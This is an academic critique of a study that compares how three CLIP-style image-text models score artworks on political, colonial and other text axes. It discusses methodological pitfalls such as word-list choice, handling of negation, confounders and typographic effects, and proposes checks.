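Boisnard suggests that Western texts often present African art in terms of colonialism, resistance and identity, while describing Western art in terms of form and technique. A model trained on such texts would treat African art as inherently political and Western art as neutral. Boisnard relates this to "algorithmic coloniality", a term that Shakir Mohamed and colleagues used in 2020 for algorithms reproducing colonial ways of thinking. SigLIP's results fit this hypothesis, but OpenAI CLIP, also trained on web captions, shows the opposite pattern. The hypothesis therefore needs an explanation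 for why such texts affected one model and not the other.

Boisnard uses t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional vectors onto a map, and finds that Picasso's works bend towards the African masks but not the reverse. Boisnard calls this a genealogy that privileges Picasso. But cosine similarity is the same in both directions, and a one-sided pattern can arise simply because the masks resemble each other more than they resemble any Picasso. A Picasso may then have a mask as its nearest neighbour while that mask's nearest neighbours are other masks. Boisnard also warns that t-SNE distorts larger distances and that these "curvatures" are only a rough guide.

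### Colonialism, the canon and a Vermeer

The largest disagreement is on the axis from formal beauty to colonialism. OpenCLIP places 248 works on the colonial side and SigLIP 28, a difference of 72.6 percentage points. Boisnard suggests that SigLIP's figure may be low because postcolonial criticism is rare in WebLI or because the model learned a different sense of "exoticism".

The first of these seems to conflict with the explanation of the masks, which assumes that SigLIP learned from texts about colonialism and resistance. Both could be true if the masks are among the 28 works on the colonial side, but Boisnard doesn't say whether they are.

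All three models lean towards subversion on the axis from canon to critique. SigLIP leans most, at 85.8%, and its scores have the smallest spread (0.013, against 0.030 for OpenAI CLIP and 0.070 for OpenCLIP). Boisnard takes this as a sign that SigLIP has stably absorbed the critical vocabulary of contemporary art history. The paper describes OpenCLIP's spread on this axis as three times SigLIP's, but it is more than five times as large. The ratio is about three for the average spreads over all the axes, which are 0.044 for OpenCLIP, 0.024 for OpenAI CLIP and 0.014 for SigLIP.

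On the ideal body axis, OpenAI CLIP places 87.8% of the works on the side of violence and trauma. Boisnard connects this with feminist and psychoanalytic readings that museums have adopted. SigLIP responds to the fetishistic and fragmented bodies of Bellmer and the painter Oda Jaune, although on the earlier axis it did not place Bellmer's figures near "human body". The two results are compatible, because a picture can lie far from "body" and close to "deformation". They show how much a model's apparent bias depends on which words the researcher puts at the other end of the axis.

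The models agree most on the axis from order to domination. Even so, two models can each place a quarter of the works on the domination side without placing the same works there. SigLIP gives Vermeer's *The Music Lesson*, in which a man stands beside a woman at a keyboard, a score of +0.026, on the side of domination. OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP score it −0.066 and −0.083, on the side of order.

Boisnard considers this consistent with the idea that SigLIP has learned to associate the bourgeois home with men's power over women, but one painting is weak evidence for that. *The Wine Glass* also shows a man standing over a seated woman, yet in that case Boisnard's explanation was that SigLIP gives more weight to the room than to the people. It would help to know whether other interiors with couples score high on domination, and whether similar interiors without a man score lower.

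### Sensitivity, politicization and three regimes

Boisnard uses the term "algorithmic sensitivity" for the features that make a particular model place one picture far from another. In this account, the sensitivity depends on the training data and the training objective. It involves no intention, and it is not a bias in the sense of breaking a norm. OpenAI CLIP's response to Kosuth's neons would be an example.

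In "computational latent politicization", political categories form in a model's space without anyone putting them there, because people write about different kinds of art in different ways. Aylin Caliskan and colleagues showed in 2017 that word embeddings associate women with family and men with careers, and Boisnard extends their work to pictures.

To support this account, Boisnard follows the philosopher Michel Foucault in treating a training dataset as a kind of archive, which makes some associations more likely than others without fixing what a model can produce. Boisnard also borrows the term "ideologeme" from the literary theorist Fredric Jameson, meaning a unit of meaning smaller than an ideology. On this view, SigLIP places certain masks close to certain words, and this closeness could become part of an ideology about African art but isn't one itself.

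"Algorithmic sensitivity" largely names a difference that anyone can observe by running the models. "Latent politicization" also includes the claim that the captions caused the difference. Boisnard infers what the captions were like from the scores, so the scores can't also serve as independent evidence about the captions.

The paper then sorts the models into three "scopic regimes". The historian Martin Jay used this term in 1988 for different ways of seeing in modern Western culture, such as orderly perspective and the excess of the Baroque. Boisnard's versions are:

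- *entropic* for OpenCLIP, whose political associations are an accidental inheritance from the uncurated web
- *institutional* for OpenAI CLIP, which reproduces the hierarchies of Western museums
- *semiotic* for SigLIP, which applies the vocabulary of contemporary critical theory consistently, and perhaps too systematically

The spread measures how far apart a model places different artworks. Much of the case for calling OpenCLIP entropic and SigLIP coherent depends on it, and Boisnard describes OpenCLIP, which has the largest average spread, as the most unstable of the three models. A large spread could equally mean that a model distinguishes more sharply between works. As Boisnard notes, the models are deterministic, so the same picture and the same words give the same score every time. Showing instability would require other evidence, such as scores that change a lot when the researcher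 swaps a word for a synonym.

The label for OpenAI CLIP also has little support. Boisnard says the model learned from curated institutional and alternative texts, but Radford and colleagues say its training data came from the internet, as LAION's did. SigLIP's supposed leaning toward critical theory shows on the political and subversion axes but not on the colonial one, where it identified only 28 works and a critical theorist would surely have identified more.

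In *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026), Boisnard argues similarly that technical mechanisms in large language models produce some biases of their own. One of these mechanisms is the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that a model processes. The same sentences need between 1.6 and almost 4 times as many pieces in Arabic as in English, depending on the system. Boisnard could measure this mechanism directly by counting the pieces, whereas the comparison of artworks has only the outputs of three finished models.

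### Limits and later work

Boisnard acknowledges most of these difficulties. The collection is large enough to show trends between the models but too small to generalize from, and choosing the works by the researcher's own criteria may have introduced confirmation bias. The five axes overlap, and Boisnard didn't measure by how much. Some words appear on two axes. "Harmony" describes both the ideal body and order, and "domination" belongs to both colonialism and power. The t-SNE maps all used the same settings.

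According to the paper, the comparison can't separate the effect of training data from that of architecture. Doing so would require access to OpenAI's and Google's training data, or experiments that change one factor at a time. This is a substantial concession because the three regimes are largely claims about training data.

The paper also grants that the words at each pole reflect Boisnard's own critical assumptions, and that other wordings would probably give different results. It says this would confirm the thesis by showing how unstable the link between distance and meaning is. But if the results change with the wording, it is harder to attribute 59.4% to SigLIP rather than to the phrase "political engaged". Because the thesis is about differences between models, those differences need to hold under at least some other wordings.

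The comparison includes no significance tests. This hardly matters for the largest gaps, because chance doesn't move 220 of 303 works from one side to the other. It matters more for small gaps, such as the eight-work difference between OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP on the subversion axis, and for claims about groups. The 15 masks, for example, look alike, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent cases would. No test can make up for how the works were chosen if the aim is to draw conclusions about African or European art in general.

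Boisnard also proposes the concept of "emergent bias" for leanings that only a comparison between models can reveal. Nobody appears to have rerun the three models on the same artworks to check whether differences like these are stable, which is a separate question from whether they amount to bias.

The closest later study is by Bux and colleagues, who also included OpenAI's ViT-L/14 but don't cite Boisnard. On the style axes for their grey 3D shapes, SigLIP 2 had an average rank correlation of 0.41 with both CLIP and OpenCLIP, while the correlation between CLIP and OpenCLIP was only 0.34. The highest correlation, 0.47, was between SigLIP 2 and two models of quite different design, Qwen3-VL-Embedding and ALIGN (which uses an older type of image network).

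On these shapes, the sigmoid loss did not set SigLIP 2 apart in the way Boisnard's account of SigLIP suggests it would. The comparison is loose because Bux and colleagues used a newer SigLIP and a larger OpenCLIP, and because paintings carry far more cultural associations than grey jars and bookshelves.

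## Choosing the words at each end of the axis

Subtracting the embedding of one phrase from that of another gives a text axis, even if the phrases are as unrelated as "teapot" and "Tuesday". The researcher therefore has to choose opposites, such as "political" and "apolitical", that describe something pictures can differ in. Most of the evidence on how to choose them comes from research on word embeddings.

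### Single words, lists and sentences

A single word is simple but often ambiguous. Radford and colleagues' text encoder works on lower-case text, so the "canon" of art history is the same input as the camera brand Canon, which photo captions probably mention far more often. In a list such as "museum, canon, heritage, masterpiece, tradition", the other words can outweigh an unintended meaning of one word.

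An and colleagues extended each pole into a list by adding a word's nearest neighbours, but these can reflect the wrong sense of the word. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) gives the example of an axis from "green" to "experienced", where the neighbours of "green" include "red" rather than "inexperienced".

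Lucy and colleagues took synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet instead, with almost ten adjectives per pole on average. To test an axis, they left out one adjective at a time, built the axis from the rest, and checked which side the missing adjective fell on. An axis passed if, on average, the adjectives from each pole fell on their own side. Of 723 axes, 503 passed with GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, and 512 passed with the best of their other methods. About three in ten axes failed in both cases, even though their words came from a dictionary.

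The same test would work on Boisnard's lists and needs no pictures. One could leave out "protest", build the canon axis from the other words, and check whether "protest" falls on the side of "subversion". Passing would show only that the words in the list are consistent with one another as text.

A researcher can turn a list of words into a pole by embedding the whole list as one string, or by embedding each word separately and averaging the vectors. Boisnard doesn't say which method the study used. The full poles of the light axis were "deep shadow underexposed darkness" and "bright overexposed highlight luminosity", which look like single strings. The five later axes appear as lists with commas and could have been made either way.

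If the words at each end of the axis are encoded separately and averaged, every word has the same weight, and the axis score is the mean cosine with the right-hand words minus the mean cosine with the left-hand words. If they are encoded as one string, the weights depend on how the text encoder combines them. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied phrases that name two objects, using a small version of OpenAI's CLIP and everyday photographs. A phrase's similarity to a photograph was close to an almost equally weighted mean of the similarities for the two objects. Replacing "and" with "or" changed the order of the photographs about as little as a trivial rewording did. One string may therefore come close to an average, but nobody has shown this for five abstract nouns, so both scores are worth computing.

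If a researcher averages the word vectors at each end of the axis, rescaling those averages to length 1 can shift an image's score. The average of several different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, and the more they differ, the shorter it is. Suppose the five words on the left have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and the five on the right 0.7, so the averages have lengths of about 0.92 and 0.87. An image with a mean cosine of 0.15 to both lists scores zero with the unscaled averages. With the rescaled averages, the cosines become 0.164 and 0.172, and the image scores +0.008. That is three times as far from zero as African mask 1 in OpenAI's CLIP, entirely because the right-hand list is more varied. Either version is defensible, but readers need to know which one produced the percentages.

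A third option is a full phrase built from a template, such as "an artwork about colonialism". It resembles the captions a model learned from, and it resolves some ambiguities, since "a formal composition" can't refer to evening dress. Most of what the template adds to both poles cancels when one pole is subtracted from the other. The template should fit every work, so "a painting about" is a poor choice for a collection with masks and neon signs. "Of" and "about" also differ in meaning, because a painting of a factory need not be about labour. Bux and colleagues found that templates raised agreement between models even on meaningless axes, so higher agreement alone is not a reason to prefer them.

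Boisnard mentions no template, and English captions would not normally contain the phrase "political engaged". It resembles the French *art engagé*, meaning politically committed art, but in English captions "engaged" may more often describe couples who plan to marry. Testing a French version of the axis would be a natural check in a multilingual model such as SigLIP 2. In OpenAI's CLIP, which learned mostly from English, a different result in French might only reflect the model's weak French. Erk and Apidianaki note that axes built from opposed words have worked in other languages, but that those languages lack the human ratings needed to correct the axes.

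### Political and apolitical

Bux and colleagues left out pairs of adjectives that differ only by a negating prefix, such as comfortable–uncomfortable, because their embeddings are nearly identical. "Political" and "apolitical" also differ only by such a prefix.

CLIP-style models generally handle negation badly. *HANCLIP* (2026) describes many modern models as close to chance on queries that depend on it. Alshehri and colleagues ranked photographs by how well they matched "a dog", then by how well they matched "no dog", and did the same for other objects. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, about the same as after a trivial rewording (0.95). When they compared a photograph with the object to one without it, the one without it matched the "no" phrase better only 11.2% of the time. For five versions of CLIP with further training, most of them aimed at negation, the figure was between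 9.3% and 19%.

The text encoder does capture some information about negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy, using the encoder's state at its fourth layer. But the signal is clearer in the middle layers than in the late ones, and a text axis uses only the final embedding. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that a sentence and its negation still lie close together in that embedding.

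An axis handles negation somewhat better than a search does, because it subtracts what the two phrases share. When Alshehri and colleagues ranked photographs by the difference between the embeddings of "not X" and "X", a photograph without the object came ahead of one with it about 70% of the time, well above chance. But the difference was only 0.31 times as long as an embedding, so the two phrases had a cosine of about 0.95. It also pointed in a similar direction for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. An axis from "apolitical" to "political" could therefore point in a similar direction to one from "not a cat" to "a cat".

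Each of Boisnard's poles contains a second word, which could make the problem worse. If a two-word phrase behaves like an average, and "political" and "apolitical" nearly cancel out, the axis mostly reflects the difference between "engaged" and "neutral". In captions, "neutral" often refers to colours such as beige and grey. Boisnard does not report testing for this cancellation, but one could do so by ranking the artworks on an axis from "neutral" to "engaged" and comparing the order with the published one. A rank correlation close to 1 would mean that the word "political" contributes almost nothing.

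Signs of this fault can include a very high cosine similarity between the poles, a small spread of axis scores, and almost the same ranking of images for each pole alone. None is conclusive by itself. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, compared pairs of opposites with pairs of synonyms in text embedding models and found that their cosine similarities had similar distributions, so good opposites can also lie close together.

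Similar poles tend to make weaker axes. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) generated random pairs of word lists and measured how well a single direction captured the difference between the lists in each pair. The more similar the lists were, the less well the direction captured their difference (a correlation of −0.67). *[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis on four collections of text and found the same pattern in Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, but almost none in two sets of book reviews. The pattern held in all four collections when the measure was instead how far apart the axis ranked the two lists.

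The usual remedy is to describe what a work does instead of what it lacks. "An artwork that protests against a war" is easy to write, but its opposite is harder because being apolitical is an absence. "A still life with flowers" avoids a negative prefix but makes the axis about subject matter. Comparing "a political artwork" with "an artwork" leaves the subject unspecified, though the embeddings of the two phrases will again be close together.

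### Formal beauty and colonialism

On Boisnard's most divisive axis, "aesthetic, decorative, formal, timeless, universal" stands opposite "colonialism, domination, exoticism, exploitation, otherness". These lists are not opposites, and they differ in at least four ways:

- **Subject:** the right-hand words name historical and social matters, while the left-hand words name no subject at all.
- **Tone:** the left-hand words are neutral or pleasant, and most of the right-hand ones are not.
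- **Register:** "decorative" is at home in a shop, and "otherness" in a seminar.
- **Grammar:** the left-hand words are mostly adjectives, and the right-hand ones are nouns.

A difference in axis scores could come from unintended associations with the words at either end. A model might place a picture on the colonial side because it is gloomy, or a poster on the formal side because shops call posters decorative.

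A work can also be both formal and colonial. Gauguin's paintings of Tahiti are highly decorative, and much of the writing about them concerns colonialism. If a model has learned both associations, they cancel out, and a painting may score near zero. The axis from order to domination has a similar problem, since "authority" and "control" are ways of keeping order.

Ranking the artworks on an axis from "pleasant" to "unpleasant" can help detect a difference in tone. If the order closely matches the order on the colonial axis, tone may explain most of the result. The two lists can also become separate axes, with "an artwork about colonialism" opposite "an artwork about family life" on one, and "a strictly composed picture" opposite "a loosely composed picture" on the other. Works that are both formal and colonial would then score high on both. The new phrases need the same scrutiny as the old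 ones, but the phrases in each pair differ in fewer ways.

Even when the words at each end of the axis are true opposites, a work's closeness to one of them doesn't show how the work relates to it. Lucy and colleagues found that health occupations lay close to adjectives such as "unhealthy" and "asthmatic", presumably because doctors work among the sick. Similarly, a picture close to "domination" might celebrate domination, criticize it, or have reached a museum because of it.

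### The researcher's theory in the word list

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and five used hand-picked lists. Some lists contained the prejudice they were meant to detect. One for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". Another, for domestic work, included "mom", which builds a link between women and housework into the measurement.

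They then measured how close words for women were to words for unpleasant things in two sets of book reviews, one of romance novels and one of history and biography. They used several published lists of words for women, including one of words such as "she" and "her", one of family words such as "sister" and "daughter", and one of occupations such as "nanny" and "librarians". The difference between the two genres ranged from almost none to large depending on the list, so a researcher could have reached a different conclusion by borrowing a different paper's list. The repeat study by van der Togt and colleagues also found large variation between lists.

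Boisnard's body axis is a clear example of a word list shaped by theory. It groups "sexuality" with "violence" and "trauma", opposite "beauty" and "harmony". Someone else might well put sexuality with beauty, or leave it out. With this list, an erotic but peaceful nude can score towards the trauma end and so contribute to the finding that OpenAI's CLIP is sensitive to "corporeal transgression".

"Exoticism" and "otherness" raise a similar concern on the colonial axis. Both describe how Western viewers have seen art from elsewhere, so an African mask may be close to them only because the model recognizes it as African. In that case, choosing these words means assuming part of what the study set out to find.

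It also weakens Boisnard's description of SigLIP as a model that applies the vocabulary of critical theory. "Subversion", "transgression" and "resistance" appear in the results because the researcher entered them. The study doesn't compare these words with ordinary ones such as "rude" or "unusual", which might have matched the same works.

Boisnard acknowledges this problem. As a remedy, Antoniak and Mimno recommend defining the concept, publishing every word list with the reasons for it, and comparing it with alternatives. It would also help to get lists from people who disagree, such as a curator with a formalist approach and another with a postcolonial one. A finding that holds with only one of their lists depends on that curator's approach.

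### Correcting an axis with human ratings

Erk and Apidianaki measured how often axes built from opposed words put pairs of items in the same order as human raters did, for properties such as the danger of animals and the cost of clothing. With GloVe, the axes averaged 0.64, where guessing gives about 0.5.

The average hides large differences, as these examples show:

| Items and property | Opposed words only | Opposed words plus ratings |
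|---|---|---|
| Sports by speed | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| US states by cost | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Animals by intelligence | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Clothing by wealth | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Animals by danger | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| First names by gender | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The speed, cost and intelligence axes were no better than guessing, although these qualities seem no harder to put into words than danger. Without the ratings, a researcher would still have obtained a neat ranking of sports from slow to fast and might have believed it.

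Adding ratings of some of the items raised the average with GloVe to 0.80. The weakest fifth of the axes gained 27.3 points, compared with 1.7 for the strongest fifth. With GloVe, opposed words alone had already scored 0.73 for the formality of words and 0.74 for their complexity, and adding ratings lowered both scores slightly.

Ratings alone did poorly, at 0.54. With 300 numbers per embedding and often only about 50 items, many directions fit the ratings perfectly, and Erk and Apidianaki got a perfect fit even after scrambling the ratings. The opposed words kept the axis close to a sensible direction. The same risk exists for a few hundred artworks in a model with 768 numbers per embedding, so anyone correcting an axis this way should test it on works not used in the correction.

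*WP-CLIP* (2025) used existing annotations of artworks to develop CLIP-based scores for Wölfflin's five principles of art history. An axis fitted to ratings of political engagement would reflect what the raters consider political, so it could not independently show how the model's associations differ from their judgments.

### A paraphrase test

A cheaper check is to reword the poles and see what changes. It can't prove that an axis measures politics, but it does show whether a result depends on one phrase. Ten versions of each pole are enough for a useful test:

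1. Write down what the axis should measure, for example whether a work takes a side on a public issue.
2. Ask people who haven't seen any scores to write ten phrases for each pole. The two poles should match in length, tone and grammar, and avoid "no", "not" and negating prefixes.
3. Embed all 20 phrases in every model and compute their cosines with every image. For Boisnard's 303 pictures, that is 6,060 cosines per model.
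4. Pair the phrases at random into ten axes, so that no two axes share a phrase.
5. For each model, report the lowest, middle and highest percentage of works on the right-hand side, and the rank correlations between the ten orders of the images.
6. Compare the models separately for each pair of phrases.

An odd result is not a good reason to drop a phrase. If a phrase turns out to be ambiguous, the researcher can publish the results with and without it.

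If the percentage ranges from 10% to 80% across wordings but the rank correlations stay high, the wording mostly affects the offset. The order of the works may then still be informative, but a statement such as "59.4% of the works are political" is not. If the order changes too, the phrases are measuring different things.

The figures from Alshehri and colleagues give a rough idea of what rank correlations to expect. Pairs of single queries about objects correlated at 0.95 when one was a trivial rewording of the other and at 0.27 when they were unrelated. Correlations between axes will probably be lower in both cases, because the subtraction removes much of what all queries have in common.

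Step 6 matters most for claims about models. SigLIP's percentage might vary widely with the wording but still exceed OpenCLIP's for all ten pairs, which would make the difference between the models much more convincing. If SigLIP's percentage were higher for only six of the ten, the published gap would reflect the choice of phrase more than a difference between the models.

A study with several axes should also measure how much they overlap. Bux and colleagues found that the cosines between their style axes had an average absolute value between 0.09 and 0.15, depending on the model. Minimalist–ornate and simple–complex were the most closely matched pair of style and geometric axes, at 0.24 on average and 0.42 at most.

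Boisnard's five axes share other words besides the two mentioned earlier. "Tradition" is on the left of both the canon and order axes, and "oppression" is on the right of both the conflict and order axes. One shared word has little effect by itself. If the words in each list were averaged and were otherwise unrelated, sharing "tradition" would give the canon and order axes a cosine of only 0.09. Related words such as "harmony", "balance" and "proportion" probably raise the cosine further, so the actual angles are worth measuring.

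Even axes at right angles can rank a collection in the same way. Suppose one axis runs along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), and all the images lie on the diagonal between them. Any image that scores higher on one axis also scores higher on the other, so the rank correlation is 1. This could happen if, say, the violent pictures in a collection were also the modern ones. Researchers should therefore report the rank correlation between the artworks' scores on each pair of axes as well as the angle, because two axes that put the works in nearly the same order don't count as two separate findings.

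## Choosing the artworks and ruling out other explanations

The share of works on the political side depends on the collection as well as on the phrases. SigLIP put 180 of Boisnard's 303 pictures (59.4%) on that side. Replacing 50 of them with pictures from the other side would have lowered the share to 42.9%, with the same model and phrases. Differences between models also depend on the selection. If two models agree about oil paintings but disagree about masks, the gap between them grows with the number of masks.

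### What a collection brings with it

Boisnard chose the works personally. Asperti and colleagues took 1,521 works from a museum collection of more than 130,000 and left out sculpture and modern art because these might be harder for CLIP. Nearly half of their selection is Baroque, Renaissance or Impressionist.

Copyright also limits the choice of artworks, since museums mostly release images of works in the public domain. Only 865 of the 249,351 Metropolitan Museum images that Taylor and colleagues scored came from the department of modern and contemporary art, so they added 81,444 images from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, mostly of works by artists active between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s. A study of political art that relies on open museum images will miss most of the protest art of the past hundred years.

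Groups of artworks often differ in medium, which can create a false result. Suppose a model gives every sculpture a score of +0.03 and every painting −0.01, wherever it comes from. If the African works are 80% sculptures and 20% paintings, and the European works are the reverse, the African works average +0.022 and the European ones −0.002. This difference comes entirely from the medium, but it could be mistaken for a finding about African art. Medium is a confounder in this example because it varies with the group and could explain the difference in scores.

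The model's input is also only a photograph of each artwork, and the embedding retains traces of the camera and the image processing. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of 47 image encoders. With the best CLIP-style models, the classifiers could tell with more than 80% accuracy how much an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized. In one version of OpenAI's CLIP, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not). The figure was 59% for a SigLIP model and at most 58.3% for the encoders trained without text.

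Boisnard's files come from mixed sources. The two files of Dix's street scene, which may show the same painting, differ by 0.008 on the political axis, about a seventh of the full range of political scores in OpenAI's CLIP. Three of the 15 mask files end in ".jpeg" and the other twelve in ".jpg", so they may come from different sources. The three average −0.007 on the political axis and the twelve average −0.017. Three files are too few to attribute this difference to the source, and those masks may look different, but it is easy to check whether the source affects the scores.

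Saving all files at the same size and compression helps a little, although it can't undo earlier processing. Photographing the same thing twice gives better evidence. Ramos and colleagues took 730 pairs of photographs, using a smartphone and an older digital camera to capture each object or scene from the same angle. A museum could do the same with 30 or 40 works to measure how much scores change when only the photograph differs.

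A model's training data may also include images from the collection. A famous Vermeer is on the web in many copies with many captions, while a photograph of an anonymous mask may be there once or not at all. The Vermeer's score can then reflect what people wrote about that painting, while the mask's score reflects what they wrote about similar-looking objects. For OpenCLIP, researchers can search for the works in the image links and captions that LAION published. For the other two models, they can do a rough check by comparing well-known and obscure works by the same artist to see whether the famous ones score differently.

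### Words inside pictures

OpenAI's CLIP ranked Kosuth's neon works among the brightest in Boisnard's collection. These works are made of words, and CLIP-style models can recognize words in images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) first described how this affects classification. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label on an object, and CLIP classified the object as whatever was written on the label.

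The training data explain why. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that 54.6% of the LAION-2B images it examined contained text, and that around 60% of the captions for those images repeated at least one of the words exactly. A model that can read will therefore often find the right caption without recognizing anything else in the picture.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. For comparison, they made a second version of each photograph with the word covered in the note's colour, and a third with the word added back in a printed typeface. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. The table shows how often three models close to Boisnard's chose the object.

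| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| SigLIP Large | 99.6% | 86.5% | 80.1% |

OpenAI's CLIP scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it chose the written word more often than the object. Across 99 models, handwritten notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and larger notes lowered it more. In a photograph of a neon work, the words can fill most of the picture.

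The order of Kosuth's four neons suggests that OpenAI's CLIP didn't score their words for brightness, even though it is the best of the three models at reading text and the only one with the neons in its top ten for brightness. The works spell out their titles. *Four Colors Four Words*, which doesn't mention light, has the highest score of the four, and *Neon Electrical Light English Glass Letters* has the lowest.

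Boisnard's explanation is that captions containing "neon" taught the model to connect such works with light, which would not require it to read the artwork. A simpler possibility is that the pole "bright overexposed highlight luminosity" fairly describes a glowing tube against a black background, even if most of the picture is dark.

Editing the images would help separate these explanations:

- **Other words:** change the text to "deep shadow" but keep the glowing tubes. If the model is reading, the score should fall.
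- **No words:** bend the tubes into meaningless shapes of the same size and brightness. If the glow is responsible, the score should barely change.
- **No neon:** print the original words in black on white, next to a version with unrelated words. Any difference between the two must come from the text.

Text can also affect scores on the political axis, where OpenAI's CLIP ranks Kosuth's *Neon* second in the collection. A poster that contains the word "protest" might score high because of that word alone. Removing a poster's slogan would change the artwork, but a researcher can report the results with and without works that contain legible text. Watermarks and museum labels should be removed because they are not part of the work.

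*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the effect inside the model. It uses attention heads, the parallel units through which a transformer passes information between parts of an image. In five OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, the researchers identified the heads that respond mainly to written words and blocked the information those heads take from the image patches. Average accuracy on photographs with misleading words added rose from 57.7% to as much as 76.7%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 81.5% by at most one point. Blocking a head only when it was unusually active lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

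Reading is therefore still a problem in the unmodified models, and blocking these heads doesn't remove it completely. But a researcher could also use the method as a test, by calculating every axis score with the reading heads on and off and looking closely at the works whose scores change most. To test the neons this way, the researcher would first have to find the corresponding heads in OpenAI's CLIP.

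### African art, or masks?

SigLIP gave its two highest political scores to African masks. These works are African, but they are also masks, faces and carved objects, and the images are photographs of objects, often on a plain background. Any of these properties could have raised the scores.

An image's background can strongly affect how CLIP-style models classify it. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2 on video frames that showed a person doing one activity against the background of another. Given 400 activities to choose from, CLIP picked the person's activity 4.3% of the time and the one that matched the background 15.1% of the time. SigLIP 2 had similar results. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), CLIP tended to label pictures with railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object in front of the tracks had nothing to do with trains.

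A plain grey background doesn't suggest an activity, but it is typical of museum and auction catalogues, and a model may have learned to associate it with the language of those catalogues. Lighting also differs between types of artwork. In *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026) point out that photographers light paintings evenly but light sculptures from one side, which creates highlights and shadows.

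Background and lighting can't fully explain SigLIP's political top ten, because it also includes four Picassos, one of them in a file called "Picasso masque". These are presumably paintings, so stylized faces may matter more than photographed objects. But the list also includes a Russolo and Meidner's *Apocalypse*, which are neither African nor masks.

A matched comparison could settle much of this. It needs at least four groups: African masks, European masks (such as carnival masks), African carvings that are not masks, and European carvings that are not masks. The table shows three possible patterns, with invented average scores.

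| Group | Masks score high | African works score high | Only African masks score high |
|---|---|---|---|
| African masks | +0.040 | +0.040 | +0.040 |
| European masks | +0.035 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| Other African carvings | +0.005 | +0.035 | +0.005 |
| Other European carvings | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The African masks have the same average in all three columns, so we can't tell from their scores alone which pattern is right. Boisnard's explanation, that texts present African art as political, fits the second column best. It could also fit the third if people write about masks this way more often than they do about other African works.

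Japanese Noh masks would make a useful fifth group. If they score as high as the African masks while European masks don't, the model is separating European from non-European masks, and the result isn't specific to Africa. African textiles and stools, which have no faces, would help test whether the high scores depend on faces.

To test the effect of the background, the researcher can put the same mask on white, grey and black backgrounds, on a gallery wall and in a display case. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a tool that automates most of this by cutting the object out, filling the hole in the background with generated imagery, and recombining objects and backgrounds at random. The paper uses the resulting images to train classifiers, but images made this way would also work for this test. European masks should go on the same backgrounds,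 so that any traces of the editing affect both groups.

The published scores give an idea of how many masks are needed. In OpenAI's CLIP, the political scores of the 15 masks have a standard deviation of about 0.008. With that much variation and 15 masks in each of two groups, a difference below about 0.006 could easily be due to chance. About 37 masks per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.005. The number may be different for SigLIP.

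The photographs should ideally come from one museum, and whoever matches the objects by material, date and size should do so before seeing any scores. Otherwise they could too easily reject a mask as a poor match because they dislike its score.

### An audit of gender at the Metropolitan Museum

Singh and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to control for confounders in a study of this kind. They asked whether CLIP rates art by women as less valuable than art by men. They collected 1,500 records of public-domain works from nine departments of the Metropolitan Museum.

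The museum's database records gender mostly for women, so the researchers inferred the other artists' genders from their first names. They could not determine the artist's gender for 618 works. Excluding these and another 139 with missing or broken images left 743 works, 534 by men and 209 by women. A manual check of 100 artists found that 96 were labeled with the right gender.

They tested the small ViT-B/32 versions of OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP with three pairs of phrases:

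- **Masterpiece:** "an important masterpiece of fine art" and "a minor, forgettable work of art"
- **Quality:** "a museum-quality masterwork" and "an amateur painting"
- **Influence:** "a groundbreaking and influential artwork" and "a decorative craft object"

They added four neutral phrases, such as "a painting" and "a museum object", and used softmax to divide 100% among all ten phrases. A work's score on each pair is the first phrase's share minus the second's, and its overall score is the average of the three pair scores. Because these scores are differences between shares, we can't compare them directly with axis scores.

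| | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, men | −0.0035 | 0.0237 |
| Average score, women | −0.0067 | 0.0171 |
| p-value of the difference | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Men's advantage after controls | 0.0037 | 0.0065 |
| p-value after controls | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Variance explained by all factors | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Men scored slightly higher in both models, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. None of the three pairs showed a significant difference on its own, and women ranked slightly higher on the influence pair.

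A regression estimated the difference between works by men and works by women while holding medium, century and aspect ratio (width divided by height) constant. It did not control for subject, fame or the source of the photograph. All six sculptures were by men, so they provide no comparison between men and women.

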